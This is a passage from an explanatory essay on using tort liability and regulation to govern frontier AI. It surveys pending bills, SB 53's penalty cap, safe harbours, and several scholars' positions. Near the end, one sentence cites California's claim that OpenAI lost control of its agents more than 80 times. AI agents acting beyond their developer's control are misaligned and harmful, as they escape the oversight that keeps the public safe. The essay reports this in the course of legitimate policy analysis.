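| AI LEAD Act (Congress) | Would treat AI systems as products under a federal liability law | Pending or lapsed |
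| RISE Act (Congress) | Would shield developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they disclose enough about their systems | Pending or lapsed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield developers that publish safety reports from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Pending or lapsed |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

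SB 53's $1 million limit applies to the penalty for breaking that law's own rules, not to the damages that victims can claim under tort law. The penalty is a weak deterrent because, even if a violation were certain to lead to the maximum, a developer would save money by paying it instead of buying the $200 million precaution.

Under the Illinois bill, the $50 billion firm's expected tort liability would fall from $50 million to nothing if it published its safety reports and was merely careless. Supporters of such shields argue that developers need predictable rules before they will release useful products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes requiring more of developers in return for protection. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect them from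 tort suits over their customers' misuse.

A panel convened by RAND also included safe harbours, which protect companies that follow specified practices, among six possible tools for governing AI (summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A safe harbour is worthwhile only if those practices work. If they are weak, victims lose their claims and the developer gives up little in return.

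### Centrepiece, supplement or poor fit

Weil thinks liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI, and he was still arguing for this in a February 2026 talk, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He mainly argues that developers take too much risk because other people suffer most of the harm, and that liability makes developers pay for it. He would still use direct regulation for some problems, such as the publication of model weights and the hacking of models by foreign governments.

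Dickinson also prefers tort law to new AI rules, but for different reasons. He thinks that legislators cannot predict how technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape special rules to suit themselves. His argument is strongest for harms that resemble old ones, such as fraud and defamation. It is weaker for catastrophes, because judges adapt the law by deciding cases after somebody has suffered harm.

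Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about whether tort law is enough. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now calls for rules that require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent experts or officials checking their work. He would keep negligence law as well.

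Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical and think liability has limited value against many of the most serious AI risks. They would start by requiring companies to report risks and incidents, which would help regulators and give insurers some of the data they lack.

In practice, Weil and the supporters of regulation are closer than their labels suggest. Weil wants legislators to act before a catastrophe, and an insurer that can stop a developer from deploying a model acts much like a licensing agency. They disagree mainly about who should judge the risk. How well liability would work depends heavily on how many warnings come before a catastrophe. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times suggests that near misses may be common, but it does not show that many of them harmed someone who could sue.

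Ramakrishnan suggests ways to combine the two approaches. A developer that caused harm could owe extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. Their fortunes would cover very little of a $1 trillion loss, but the directors would have a strong reason to pay for the investigation beforehand. He doubts these changes would be enough without regulation, because a developer facing a large enough liability would still have reasons to avoid finding out what its models could do.
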